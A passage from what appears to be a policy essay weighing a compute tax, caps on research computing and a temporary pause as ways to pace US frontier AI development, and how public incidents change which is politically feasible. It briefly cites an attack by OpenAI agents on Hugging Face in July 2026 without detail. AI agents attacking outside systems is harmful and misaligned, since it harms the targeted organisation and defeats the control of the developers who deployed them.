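3. A separate cap on single training runs stops a company from spending its whole allowance on one huge model.
4. A company can earn a higher annual total by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the added risk.

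For example, suppose the tax starts at 50 units of computing and the cap bars companies from using more than 100. The tax rate on the next unit rises steadily from zero at 50 units to 100% at 100 units. A company that uses x units, between 50 and 100, then owes tax equal to the price of (x − 50)² ÷ 100 units. It owes the price of one unit at 60 units, 9 at 80 and 25 at 100.

Unlike the cap, the tax lets progress continue slowly, because companies below the cap will pay more tax and use more research computing as better algorithms make it more valuable. Under a cap alone, pressure builds as chips and algorithms improve, and progress jumps suddenly when the cap ends. The drawback of the tax is that it restrains companies less each year.

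The annual cap would be the hardest part to pass. It would bind the richest developers first, and officials would have to decide which of a company's activities count as research. The plan suggests estimating research computing by subtracting the computing that serves customers from the total the company owns. But a company could label research computing as serving customers, or split itself into several firms. The cap would also hold back only the leaders, so more companies would reach the frontier, which is a drawback for safety.

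Senate procedure would also tend to separate the tax from the cap. Budget reconciliation excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so the cap would probably need 60 votes. A party with a narrow majority could pass the tax alone and promise the cap for later, and the tax might then replace the cap.

The proposal leaves open whether to start with a weak version. Doing so could make a slowdown more acceptable and let officials tighten it as evidence arrived. But it would also give the government a power it might use when another tool would be better.

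*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reverses the usual order by starting with a temporary pause, its simplest measure, instead of weaker limits. The government could impose the pause by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. It could then let research resume under more detailed rules. One option would reserve 70% of computing for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for improving capabilities, and officials would adjust these shares as they measured progress. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The last and most difficult would limit each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe.

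The group thinks the US could begin a pause with almost no preparation. If so, the argument that a compute tax would help build measurement is much weaker, because the crudest pause needs little measurement. Finer rules would still need auditors with deep access to the companies, and a tax could help train them. But the pause lacks votes, and a small tax does little to win them.

### How incidents change the order

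The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave campaigners a concrete example of a danger that had sounded speculative. That July and August, the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with men and women on both sides. The story began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raised future catastrophes. But it was a case for safety guardrails, so the results don't show whether the incident made people want a tax or a pause.

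Members of Congress responded mostly by proposing liability, as in the Hawley–Murphy bill and Lori Trahan's draft, and powers to stop particular models. Sponsors of that summer's AI tax proposals instead cited jobs, household bills and public services.

A break-in has a victim and a company that failed to prevent it, so legislators naturally ask who should pay and why nobody could stop it, and a tax on all developers doesn't address either question. A wave of layoffs would probably favor taxes, because many people would need money and there would be no single culprit. The order of political feasibility therefore depends on which kind of harm happens first.

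The July attack wasn't the only cause of the change. In May, *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) already described a "sea change" in the AI policy debate within days.

Germany's experience suggests that the policies a government can adopt after an accident depend on earlier preparation. Within months of the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government decided to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022. Its environment ministry had already spent years commissioning studies of how the country could run largely on renewable energy, and Pahle and colleagues think these probably influenced that year's energy decisions. If a serious AI accident happened now, American courts could apply a new liability rule to later cases with their existing staff, but a cap on research computing would first need someone who could measure it.
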